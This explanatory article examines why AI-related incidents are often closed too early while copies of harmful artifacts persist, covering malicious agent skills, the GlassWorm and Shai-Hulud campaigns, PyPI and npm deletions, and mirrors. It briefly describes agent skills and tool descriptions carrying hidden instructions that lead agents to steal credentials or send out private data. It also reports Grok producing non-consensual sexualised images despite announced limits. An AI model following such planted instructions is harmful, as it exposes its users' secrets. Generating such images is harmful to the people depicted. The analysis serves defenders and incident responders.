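# Premature closure of AI incidents and the continued spread of disclosed harms

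## AI incidents, shared files and how copies are made

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or an artifact used to build or extend one, causes or contributes to harm. An artifact is a file or bundle of files that others can obtain and reuse, such as a training dataset, a model, a software package or a folder of instructions for an AI agent (a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks). When someone discovers that an artifact is harmful, its host or author usually removes it, and most people then consider the matter finished, even though copies may still be in use. Premature closure means treating an incident as resolved while the disclosed harm can still reach people through a copy, an installed instance or something made from the original.

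*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which the security firm Zenity Labs found a campaign that used instructions for AI agents to steal passwords and keys from programmers' machines. The instructions had been installed more than 1.7 million times. The hosting platforms removed the listings and code repositories within twelve hours of hearing about them, but the instructions remained in other people's repositories, on websites that had copied the listings, and on the machines of people who had already installed them.

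### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and adopts one that covers both events that did harm and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

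The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms that also accepts allegations and near misses. Editors record a report as an "issue" if no harm or near miss has occurred yet. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. On that test, the database may exclude a software package that steals passwords from AI developers, since the theft would work equally well against any other programmer. A definition that covers the artifacts used to build AI systems includes the package.

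When many people hold copies of a file, a single label of "hazard" or "incident", assigned on the day of discovery, cannot describe every holder's situation. Suppose a researcher finds a medical dataset in which someone has planted false examples so that models trained on it misbehave (data poisoning). If nobody has trained on it yet, the OECD would call it a hazard. A month later, a clinic's supplier trains a model on a copy, and the model gives a patient dangerous advice. The file is now part of an incident, while another copy sits unused on a disk elsewhere.

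### Why the harmful part is often a shared file

Some AI incidents can be stopped in one place. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could withdraw the update for everyone at once.

Many other systems contain parts that their operators did not make. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The chain can begin in the system itself, for instance in poisoned training data or a badly written standing instruction. It can then pass through the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with malicious text or a tool whose description hides an instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent's own mistakes in understanding or acting come last. A company that traces an incident to a bad tool can protect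 its own customers by no longer using it. Other companies that installed the same tool are still at risk. The share of incidents that involve shared parts is unclear, as Ezell and colleagues offer a framework with examples but no count.

### Four kinds of artifact

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as captioned photographs or pages of text, that developers use to train or test models. University groups, companies and volunteers publish datasets on their own websites or on a model hub, a service that hosts models and datasets for download. Hugging Face is the best-known hub. Often the user only writes the dataset's name in a line of code, and a software library downloads the files.

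An AI model is stored as files containing the numbers that training produces and the settings needed to run it. Some companies keep these files private and sell access to the model. Other companies, and many individuals who have adapted someone else's model, upload the files to an online hub. Whoever downloads them can run the model without further contact with the publisher.

A software package is a bundle of code that programmers install by name from a registry, a service that lists and distributes packages or skills. The main registry for Python is PyPI, and the main one for JavaScript is npm. Companies and individual programmers publish there. Packages commonly depend on other packages, which the installing program also fetches, so a typical machine contains a good deal of code that its owner never chose.

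The agent skill is the newest of the four. The Agent Skills website describes a skill as a folder with one required file, which holds a name, a description and written instructions for a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. When the agent starts, it loads only its skills' names and descriptions. If a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running scripts where instructed. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

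According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone whose account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, is old enough can upload a skill to ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. ClawHub runs automated checks, and moderators can hide skills they judge harmful. Other services only link to skills. The skills in the skills.sh directory, for example, are stored in GitHub repositories, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The directory and the repository are separate channels, meaning places where someone can obtain or run an artifact, so deleting a directory entry does not remove the repository.

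"Plugin" has meant two different things. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran on their providers' servers, and no plugin code ran on the user's machine, as Li and colleagues describe. When OpenAI shut them all down on April 9, 2024, no user had a copy to keep running. An OpenClaw plugin, like a skill, is a package that the user installs. This difference between a service and a file causes most of the trouble with takedowns, in which a host or author removes an artifact from one channel.

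### How a copy comes about

Downloading is the obvious way to copy a shared file, and it usually happens because somebody decides to do it. That decision may be small, though, since a script somebody wrote last year can repeat the download every night.

A cache is a store of files that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to fetch them again. The program makes these copies automatically. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes the cache shared by many popular AI libraries and applications. Each model or dataset gets a folder on the user's disk, with a separate view for every version fetched, so fetching a corrected release does not overwrite the faulty one. Finding a file in the cache involves checking only the disk, and nothing in the layout requires the page the file came from to still exist.

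A mirror is a server that automatically copies the contents of a registry or site and serves them itself. People run mirrors for speed, or so that work can continue when the original is down. Once someone sets up a mirror, a program copies files on a schedule, thousands at a time, without anyone looking at them. If a file is deleted from the source, the mirror may delete its copy or keep it, depending on the mirroring tool and its settings.

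A fork is a separate copy of a code repository, kept under another account. A person has to create it, which takes a click or two. According to GitHub's *Forks*, deleting a private repository also deletes its private forks, but deleting a public one leaves its forks in place, and an active fork becomes the new parent repository. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, the company does not automatically disable forks when it disables the parent over a copyright complaint. Forking can also produce copies in bulk. OpenClaw's public archive of every version of the skills on its registry had about 1,100 forks by April 2026.

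A re-upload is a copy of a removed artifact that somebody publishes again, under the same or another name. That person may be the attacker, or someone who found the artifact useful and didn't want to lose it. A derivative is an artifact made from another one, such as a relabelled dataset or a fine-tuned model (one trained further). People usually make derivatives deliberately too, but they may not know that the source was harmful, and the derivative may share no complete file with it.

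The installed instance is the copy that runs. ClawHub's command-line tool installs a skill as a folder on the user's machine and places a record of the version beside it. With most agents, that folder keeps its permissions. Li and colleagues point out that a user approves a skill once, at installation, and that the approval holds for all later sessions, even if the contents change. For someone trying to stop a harm, an installed instance matters more than an archived one, because an archived copy does nothing until somebody fetches it.

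### One skill, ten copies

In a hypothetical case, an author writes a skill that reads emailed invoices and enters them in a spreadsheet. The skill does this well, but it also sends a copy of each invoice to an outsider. The author keeps it in a public code repository and publishes it on a registry, and a bookkeeper at a small firm installs it. Three weeks later, a researcher notices the outgoing invoices and reports them. Within hours, the registry removes the listing and the code host deletes the repository, but by then there are ten copies of the skill.

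| Copy | How it arose | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bookkeeper's laptop | The bookkeeper ran the install command | Still runs; an update command would look for a listing that has gone |
| 2. The firm's shared drive | The bookkeeper copied the skill folder there, without the version record | No change |
| 3. A colleague's laptop | Automatic synchronisation with the shared drive | Still runs |
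| 4. The firm's backup | Automatic, every night | No change; restoring the backup would restore the skill |
| 5. The firm's download cache | Automatic, at the first installation | Supplies the skill to the next colleague who asks for it |
| 6. A fork | A stranger clicked a button | Stays public |
| 7. A mirror set to match the registry | Automatic, every night | Disappears at the next run |
| 8. A mirror set only to add | Automatic, every night | No change |
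| 9. A re-upload on a second registry, under a new name | A satisfied user published it there | No change |
| 10. A German "office helper" skill | Another author translated the instructions and merged them with others | No change |

People made five of the ten copies and programs made the other five. The deletion removes only one, the mirror that matches the registry. It could also reach the bookkeeper's laptop if the bookkeeper runs an update and the tool treats a missing listing as a warning. According to GitHub's documentation, a real command, *gh skill install*, writes the source repository into the skill's own file so that a later update can detect changes. But a person has to run the update, and a tool that finds nothing newer may leave the old version in place.

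The other eight copies stay as they were. They lack revocation, a signal that reaches the holders of an artifact, or their software, to stop its use. On ClawHub's moderation pages, a listing may be held, hidden, quarantined or "revoked", but OpenClaw describes these states as making the listing unavailable on the public pages from which people install. Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skills framework that carries a revocation to installed copies, because a skill is a directory of plain files and the agent does not check an authoritative source each time it uses one.

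The registry also could not write to everyone affected. ClawHub counts installations using a message that its tool may send when a logged-in user installs something, and users can turn the message off. The counts on skills.sh are anonymous. A registry of this kind would have a rough total that includes the bookkeeper, but probably no address. It would have no record of the colleague, whose laptop received the skill from a shared drive. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, third-party catalogues may also read and download the registry's contents through a public interface if they link back to the original listing. Once the registry removes that listing, the link stops working, but a catalogue that saved the files still has them.

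That evening, the skill is still sending out invoices from two laptops at the firm, and a third laptop could install it from the download cache. Anyone who visits the registry will find it gone and may reasonably conclude that the problem is over. What must be true of all ten copies, and of any that nobody has found, before anyone can say the harm has stopped?

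## What it means to call an incident resolved

Calling an incident resolved can mean making any of seven claims. A registry can check the weakest in a minute, but it may never have enough evidence to confirm the strongest. The table applies each claim to the invoice-reading skill on the evening after its deletion.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The invoice skill |
|---|---|---|
| The listing is gone | A look at the registry's public pages and search results | True |
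| The file is unreachable at its source | A direct request for every version, at the registry and at the code repository | True, if the registry deleted the files as well as the page |
| Known copies are gone | A list of copies and a check of each one | False: a fork, a re-upload and a mirror still offer it |
| Installed instances are clean | A report from each machine or its owner | False: two laptops still run it |
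| Derivatives are harmless | A record of what people made from the file (its lineage) and a test of each result | Unknown: nobody has examined the German skill |
| Victims have a remedy | A list of the people harmed and of what each received | False: nobody has told the firm's customers |
| The harm will not recur | A repair of the cause, then a period of checking | Unknown: the author could open a new account |

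One claim can be true while another higher in the table is false. The maker of a code editor can uninstall an add-on from users' machines while a mirror still serves the file, and a court can award a victim compensation while the file in the case is still on sale.

Cleaning an installed instance can take more than replacing the file. In October 2026 the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, carried a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, which connects an editor to Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor removed the bad version, and a clean one took its place, according to Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that by then the bad version had added a login key for an outsider and arranged to keep running.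 Updating the extension doesn't remove the login key, so somebody has to find it on the machine and delete it.

Evidence about recurrence is easiest to gather when the cause lies inside one organisation's system. The Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for code editors. In May 2025 researchers told it about a flaw that could have let outsiders upload extensions without permission. According to its *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* (2025), the Foundation had fully fixed the flaw seven weeks later. It then audited the registry and found no evidence of compromise, but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution. Nobody outside the Foundation held a copy of the faulty publishing system, so a repair and an audit could support a strong claim that the incident was resolved.

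### When harm continues after a response

If the registry marks the invoice skill "resolved" while the colleague's laptop is still sending invoices, the closure is premature, because the copy on the laptop already existed on the day of the announcement. Harm that continues after an announcement does not always mean that the closure was premature.

Now suppose the registry lets the author publish a corrected version, but the correction misses one of the two places where the skill sends invoices out. The updated skill still sends out users' invoices. This is an incomplete fix, and searching for old copies would not help people who have updated.

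The author might also return in the autumn with a new account and a newly written skill that steals calendars. This is a new attack by the same actor, and the registry may have handled the invoice skill well. The two cases are harder to separate if the author publishes the calendar skill from an account whose password the invoice skill stole, because the new attack then depends on damage that nobody repaired.

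Sometimes a responder leaves a copy in place on purpose. The bookkeeper's firm may find the skill in last month's backup and decide that the risk doesn't justify rewriting it. The remaining copy counts as knowingly accepted if the firm records the decision and warns whoever restores backups.

To tell these four situations apart, an investigator has to know whether the harmful file existed on the day of closure, whether it was the file researchers had disclosed, and whether the people who closed the case knew about it and said so. Those facts are often missing. One campaign can also involve several of these situations.

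### GlassWorm

GlassWorm is a malware campaign that reached programmers through code editor extensions. The extensions stole passwords and access tokens, including the tokens programmers use to publish their own extensions. *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the affected editors included AI coding tools such as Cursor and Windsurf.

In *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation declared the incident "fully contained and closed" as of October 21. It had removed every malicious extension it knew of and revoked or replaced the leaked tokens. It saw no sign of further malicious extensions "on the platform". It argued that the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of people affected because bots had inflated the count.

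Most of this concerns the registry. The Foundation did not tell people who had installed the extensions to check their machines. It was also still working on ways to prevent a recurrence, such as shorter lifetimes for publishing tokens and automatic scans of extensions before publication.

On November 6, sixteen days after the closure, Koi Security (2025), the company that had first described GlassWorm, found three more infected extensions on Open VSX. The attackers were still using the same servers as in October to send out malware and collect stolen credentials. Koi's researchers got into one of the servers and found a partial list of victims, which included dozens of developers and organisations and a government body in the Middle East. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* noted that people could still download the three extensions while they awaited removal.

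The October closure was premature for installed copies of the extensions, since a machine infected in October could still get new instructions from a working server. It is unclear how many people this harmed after October 21, because Koi published no dates for the victims, and its figure of about 10,000 new infections is a count of downloads, the kind of number the Foundation had already questioned. The closure may have been correct on the day for the listings, since Koi reported when it detected the three extensions but not when their harmful versions first appeared.

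GlassWorm kept returning. In December The Hacker News (2025) reported 24 more malicious extensions on Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace. By mid-March The Hacker News (2026) was reporting that at least 72 more had appeared on Open VSX since the end of January. Another 73 followed in April, all clones of legitimate extensions, according to The Hacker News (2026). Researchers had confirmed only six of the clones as malicious; a later update would apparently make the rest harmful.

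These were mostly new files, so they count as new attacks by the same actor and are poor evidence that the October closure was wrong. But they were not entirely separate from the earlier attacks. CrowdStrike found that the attackers had used credentials from earlier infections to plant malicious code in more than 300 GitHub repositories. They could use any uncleaned machine or unchanged password in the next wave.

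In one wave, on January 30, 2026, attackers obtained a legitimate developer's publishing credentials and released harmful versions of four established extensions. People had downloaded these extensions more than 22,000 times before the attack. Open VSX removed the harmful versions, but the researcher John Tuckner told The Hacker News (2026) that three of the four were still available on the morning of February 2, so even a reported removal needs checking. Tuckner added that removing an extension from the marketplace does not uninstall it from anyone's editor. An automatic update would replace the harmful version only once the real developer had published one with a higher version number.

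On May 26, 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut all four channels through which the attackers controlled infected machines. CrowdStrike described the result more narrowly than the Eclipse Foundation had in October. The machines could no longer receive instructions, but they still carried the malware and now contacted a harmless address run by CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike published the address so that owners could look for it in their network logs, and said that any machine with a match should be cleaned immediately. IANS's *Coordinated Takedown Disrupts Glassworm Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) quotes advisers who pointed out that stolen credentials also remained a risk.

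Four months later, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) linked GlassWorm to two malicious colour themes for editors, which had thousands of installations across the two marketplaces. The themes could be the work of the original attackers or of others who had adopted their methods.

### Grok, a service with no copies to chase

An incident ought to be easier to close when it involves a hosted service. xAI runs the chatbot Grok on its own servers, so people who edit pictures with it never receive the model. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. On January 14, 2026, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such pictures through Grok on X in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026,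 *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

Some officials responded to the announcement straight away. Ofcom, the British media regulator, called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes first.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok, as The Independent reported in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed or was vulnerable. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

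The second batch is the fairer test, since the first began on the day of the announcement. The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the batches. With batches this small, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. Grok's public account on X was by then producing far fewer sexualised pictures than before, so the limits did reduce the harm where most people had seen it.

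The Reuters reporters found that the fix was incomplete. There were no mirrors or forks to look for, one company could change the system for everyone, and outsiders could check the result by typing in a request. Being able to check so easily is a large advantage, because nobody can test a thousand unknown copies of a software package in an afternoon. The OECD's incident monitor recorded the Reuters findings in a separate entry, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

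However, the pictures Grok produced are files that anyone can save and post again, so Grok is not a pure case of a harm without copies. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Limiting new requests does not remove any of them. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), citing an investigation by the magazine *Wired*, reports that sexualised fakes of famous women were still online in June.

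Victims were still seeking a remedy in the summer. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against treating a takedown as the end of an incident has three premises:

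1. Harm can continue as long as a usable copy can reach people.
2. People usually judge an incident closed by what the host or author has done at the source.
3. Action at the source does not reach other copies.

Closure, as usually judged, therefore does not show that the harm has ended. The harm may have ended, but the takedown alone is not grounds for saying so.

In the premise about copies, whether a copy is "usable" depends partly on whether it needs a server. Old GlassWorm extensions lost much of their power after May 2026 because they could no longer get instructions from their makers. A poisoned dataset needs no server, so it will work as well in ten years as it does today.

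A count of surviving copies is a poor measure of harm, because most archived copies may sit unused and do little harm. Estimates of how many programmers still use deleted software packages are low. But installed instances are already in use, and a single use can be serious if the user is a clinic training a medical model.

The premise about how people judge closure has the least support. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, took one news article for each, and could classify the reported responses in 6,893. A response in their data may be only an announced promise or advice to users, and they did not check whether anyone carried it out. Ezell and colleagues note that incident databases depend on voluntary and mostly public information, so they usually lack the internal records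 that would show what a system did. Both findings suggest that the public mostly sees announcements, but they do not show that people treat an announcement as the end of an incident. Malaysia and the Philippines do seem to have done something close to that with Grok.

Hosts can also object that they often say only that they "removed" something, which is accurate for the platforms that took down the password-stealing agent skills in July 2026. When a host claims no more than that, any premature closure comes from the journalists, customers and database editors who take "removed" to mean the incident is over. The Eclipse Foundation went further in October 2025 when it wrote that an incident was "now resolved".

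Action at the source can reach copies that are already installed elsewhere. Microsoft keeps a block list of malicious extensions for Visual Studio Code, its widely used code editor. When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from its marketplace and adds it to the list, and the editor then uninstalls it automatically, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. This form of revocation reaches even machines whose owners have never heard of the incident.

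It works only if the editor checks the list and the machine is online. Uninstalling an extension does not bring back a stolen password or remove a login key that the extension left elsewhere. A list of names can also go out of date. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Open VSX, which also keeps a list of malicious extensions, took three names off it in August 2026 because the legitimate publishers whom the attackers had impersonated wanted to use them. That was fair to the publishers, but software that checks only names would no longer recognise an old malicious copy.

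So action at the source does not affect other copies unless the holder's software checks for a revocation and acts on it. With this exception added to the premise, the argument holds for most shared files, but not for an extension that runs only in an editor with a working block list.

### Closing a case to take the next one

The best defence of early closure is that responders have limited time and new cases keep arriving. By June 2025 Microsoft (2025) had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110, or about six reviews a week for one marketplace. Researchers linked more than 320 artifacts to GlassWorm alone between late December 2025 and the following April. If a team kept each case open until the last copy had disappeared, it would never close any, and the newest malicious extension would stay up longer while staff looked for old ones. Taking down the source first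 is usually right because it stops new downloads and takes little effort.

This justifies a team in ending its own work on a case, but not in telling everyone else that the danger has passed. People who have installed a malicious extension may read "fully contained and closed" and not check their machines, which in October 2025 could still contact the attackers. People also learn to ignore endless warnings, so a responder has to decide when to stop issuing them. But a narrower statement takes almost no effort. The Eclipse Foundation could have closed its own case on October 21 and, in the same post, told everyone who had installed one of the extensions to clean the machine and change the passwords stored on it.

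## Deleted software packages and automatic mirrors

Developers build most AI systems with packages from PyPI or npm, so a harmful package on either registry can end up inside an AI product or on the machine of someone making one. Both registries can remove a package in several ways. Some only discourage people from installing it, while others stop anyone from installing it by name. Almost none of PyPI's removal methods destroy the package's files.

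### What removal does on PyPI and npm

The mildest kind of removal, called "yanking", applies to a single release. If an owner yanks release 2.1 of a package, installers skip that release except in projects that require exactly 2.1. Those projects keep working, but they also keep using the faulty release.

*Lock the Ghost* (2026), by Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, explains that PyPI has more options for whole projects. At first a PyPI project either existed or didn't. PyPI then added quarantine, which blocks new installations while its staff investigate, and in 2025 a Python standard called PEP 792 defined four status markers: active, archived, quarantined and deprecated. An owner can still delete a project outright, and PyPI's administrators can remove one they judge malicious.

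npm handles malicious packages differently, according to Gu, Ying and colleagues, in *Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries*, who monitored six registries during 2021. It removes every version and publishes a harmless placeholder under the same name. For ordinary packages, npm's rules forbid an owner to unpublish something that other packages depend on.

| Action | What a new installation by name gets | Who can use the name afterwards |
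|---|---|---|
| An owner yanks a PyPI release | A different release, unless the project asks for exactly this one | The owner |
| A PyPI project becomes archived or deprecated | The package, marked as unmaintained or obsolete | The owner |
| PyPI quarantines a project | Nothing until the investigation ends | Nobody else |
| An owner deletes a PyPI project | Nothing | Anyone |
| PyPI removes a malicious project | Nothing | Usually nobody, because PyPI blocks the name |
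| npm removes a malicious package | A harmless placeholder | npm |

In the forum thread *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a PyPI maintainer wrote that PyPI never removes distribution files (the archives that installers download and unpack) from its storage unless the law requires it, which is "very rare". Deleting a project takes it out of the index, the list that installers search, but anyone who has a file's direct address can still download it. CERT.at pointed out that this seems to fall short of PyPI's terms of service, under which PyPI will delete a user's projects when the user closes the account. The foundation that runs PyPI was looking into this in March 2026.

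### Installing a package that no longer exists

To test what this means in practice, Kamil Mankowski of CERT.at published a package on PyPI's test site and created a small project that depended on it. The package manager uv then wrote a lock file for the project. A lock file records the exact version of each package a project uses, so that everyone who works on the project can install the same code. It usually also includes a cryptographic hash of each package file, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the file changes.

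Mankowski deleted the package and tried to install the project in a clean environment, with uv's local cache switched off. An ordinary installation failed because the index no longer listed the package, but installing from the lock file worked.

uv could still install the deleted package because its lock files contain the direct address of every package file. To save time, uv downloads from that address without consulting the index, and PyPI was still serving the file. Checking the hash doesn't prevent this, since the file is the one the lock file describes. Mankowski tried four Python package managers that support lock files, and only uv behaved this way.

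This could help attackers. North Korean groups have run fake job interviews in which applicants receive a code repository that depends on a malicious package. PyPI may remove the package quickly, but if nobody finds the repository, a lock file inside it can keep installing the malicious code. An attacker could even delete the package right after uploading it, before security companies notice it.

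To see whether anyone downloads deleted files, Mankowski looked at PyPI's download records for umap, a package its author had deleted about two months earlier. The last legitimate umap file was downloaded more than 1,000 times after January 1, 2026, mostly through uv's lock-file command. That file was harmless, and its continued availability kept some projects working. Mankowski also checked a few other removed packages and mostly found a handful of downloads by web browsers and mirroring tools.

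Mankowski suspects that few real projects depend on deleted packages, but adds that this needs proper investigation. PyPI's public data do not clearly show whether or when a package was deleted, so a researcher cannot simply count downloads after removal. The experiment proves that a deleted malicious package can still reach a new victim from PyPI's own servers, but it is not evidence that this happens often.

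### Deleted names

Deleting a package can also create a danger, because someone else may take its name. This happened to umap, in what CERT.at describes as a hijack attempt. The new owner could reuse the old version number, since PyPI only blocks reuse of an exact filename. Existing lock files protected their users because they still pointed to the old file. But a developer who regenerated a lock file while the new owner held the name could have got the new owner's code.

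Gu and colleagues counted 110,096 packages that had disappeared from PyPI. They calculated that anyone could register 85,192 of the names, or 77%, though the number may be lower because they had no complete list of the names PyPI blocks. Different maintainers had already taken over another 8,283. On npm, only 229 names had gone to different maintainers, but npm's website showed the old package's download count beside the new package, which made the new package look established.

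Other packages may still depend on a deleted package. Gu and colleagues found 561 such packages on PyPI and 228 on npm. Installing one of them normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the missing name, the installation succeeds and includes the attacker's code. PyPI now lets owners archive a project instead of deleting it, so nobody else can register the name. Deleted model names carry a similar risk.

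### Mirrors

A registry cannot delete anything from a mirror that someone else runs. npm notifies mirrors when it deletes a package, but warns authors that it cannot guarantee anyone will act on the notice.

Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, tested this by publishing an npm package that contained an access token. A large mirror copied the package within a few seconds. After the company unpublished it, that mirror stopped listing the package almost immediately but continued to serve the file for a day. Other mirrors did not remove the package.

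The company also examined 3,240 npm packages from 2020 to 2023 in which it had found leaked secrets. Owners had unpublished only 33 of them, and 32 of those were still available on a single mirror. None of the 32 contained a working key, apparently because the owners had also cancelled their keys. Cancelling a key makes every copy of it useless because the service checks the key each time someone uses it. Most malicious software can't be disabled this way because it can run without such a check.

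In one of two larger studies published in 2023, Gu and colleagues compared the six registries with 17 mirrors. They chose mainly mirrors in China because developers there use them heavily. Two PyPI mirrors held 51,387 and 32,616 packages that were no longer on PyPI. Antivirus scans and manual checks found nothing malicious among these. One npm mirror, however, still offered old versions of 1,210 packages that npm had marked as malicious.

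They also found a PyPI package, published in December 2021, that did nothing harmful itself but depended on a malicious package PyPI had removed more than nine months before. Users who tried to install the new package from PyPI got an error, but users of two popular mirrors got both packages. The maintainers of some mirrors changed their software after the researchers reported the problems, so the 2021 counts do not describe today's mirrors.

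In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) searched 14 PyPI mirrors for 2,035 known malicious packages. One mirror had 1,661 of them (82%), while another had only two. A likely reason for the difference is that some mirrors added packages but never deleted them.

The 82% is probably too high for malicious packages in general. When PyPI had already removed a package, the researchers tried to get it from one of four mirrors, including the one with the highest count, so a package that all four had deleted was less likely to enter the sample.

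Guo and colleagues also report that 72% of malicious packages remained "for an extended period" after discovery. This means that, for 72% of the 861 packages they compared, more time passed between discovery and the last recorded download than between release and discovery. A package discovered one day after release would count if a single person or mirroring program downloaded it two days later. The share of packages with over 100 downloads after discovery, 31%, is more useful, though researchers or mirrors may have made some of those downloads.

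### Illustration: twenty mirrors

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 mirrors hold a malicious package and that each has a 95% chance of applying a deletion, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 delete the package is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one copy survives. If each mirror were 99% reliable, that chance would still be 18%. Each would have to be about 99.75% reliable to bring it below 5%.

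Many mirrors run the same software, so they are not independent. If all 20 always succeeded or failed together at deleting a package, there would be a 5% chance that all 20 copies survived and a 95% chance that none did. The average number of surviving copies is one whether or not the mirrors are independent (20 × 0.05). Some mirrors also never delete anything, and one such mirror is enough to make survival certain.

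### Copies under other names

A copy on a mirror at least keeps its name, so people can search for it. *Uncovering Similar but Different Packages in PyPI and Potential Security Threats* (Park, Han and Woo, 2026) examined about 200,000 PyPI packages, nearly a third of the registry, and found 1,361 that had new names but repeated much of the code of one of the 3,000 most popular packages. In 60% of cases, the copy and the original had different maintainers.

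Researchers found 256 copies of packages with known security flaws. The copies had gone an average of 1,600 days without updates. Existing scanning tools missed over 98% of them because the tools look for names and version numbers. The people who made the copies may have meant no harm, but fixing the original package does not fix its copies.

Among 3,883 known malicious package versions, 186 were copies of popular packages with harmful code added. The researchers then searched newly published packages for the same pattern and found seven previously unreported malicious ones, none of which remain on PyPI. They compared these packages with popular ones, not with malware that PyPI had already removed, so the study does not show how often attackers re-upload the same malicious file.

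### A worm that republishes itself

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that infects npm packages. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it adds itself to the owner's other packages and releases new versions of them. It can then spread to packages owned by people who install those versions. The infected packages' original code still works, so users have little reason to suspect anything.

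The first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, in September 2025, infected more than 180 packages. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that each stolen token allowed the worm to infect up to 20 packages. Eriksen's *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* notes that a second wave began on November 24, about two weeks before npm planned to cancel an older type of token. The worm could now infect up to 100 packages per victim, according to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*. If it could not find usable tokens, it tried to delete the victim's files. The second wave affected more than 700 packages.

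The attacks came more often in 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded two campaigns in April, and Akamai described a new variant from a group called TeamPCP on May 11. TeamPCP also published the worm's source code, so anyone could make a derivative even if npm removed the original completely. A clone later infected 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat.

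Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that on May 19 attackers used a stolen maintainer account to release 639 malicious package versions within an hour. The software company JFrog counted 325 affected npm packages and found that the campaign had also reached PyPI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem*, one security company had tracked 1,055 infected versions of 502 packages on three registries across all the waves in this series.

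A descendant called ChainDrop appeared on August 4, starting in keyv, a storage library with about 150 million downloads a week. According to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), attackers released an infected version of keyv at 09:35 UTC. Just over three minutes later, the worm published itself in a package belonging to someone else. By 13:20 UTC, it had infected 444 packages and 2,212 versions.

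npm started removing infected versions at 10:39 and restored the previous version of keyv at about 11:15. All 11 packages from the initial attack were back to safe versions by 18:10. At that time, however, two packages from other companies still offered a malicious version to anyone who asked for the latest one. The worm had first reached those companies at about 10:35.

Nobody had a complete list of infected versions at the time. The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* notes that researchers' counts differed. Two days after the attack, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the number at over 1,300, far below Likhith's count. A company that checked its systems against the shorter list could have missed an infection.

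Another attack on August 28 put ten malicious versions of a single package on npm, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). All ten had valid certificates of origin, as did the infected version of keyv. The keyv attackers had taken over the developer's GitHub account and used the project's own release system, so the certificate correctly recorded where the file came from.

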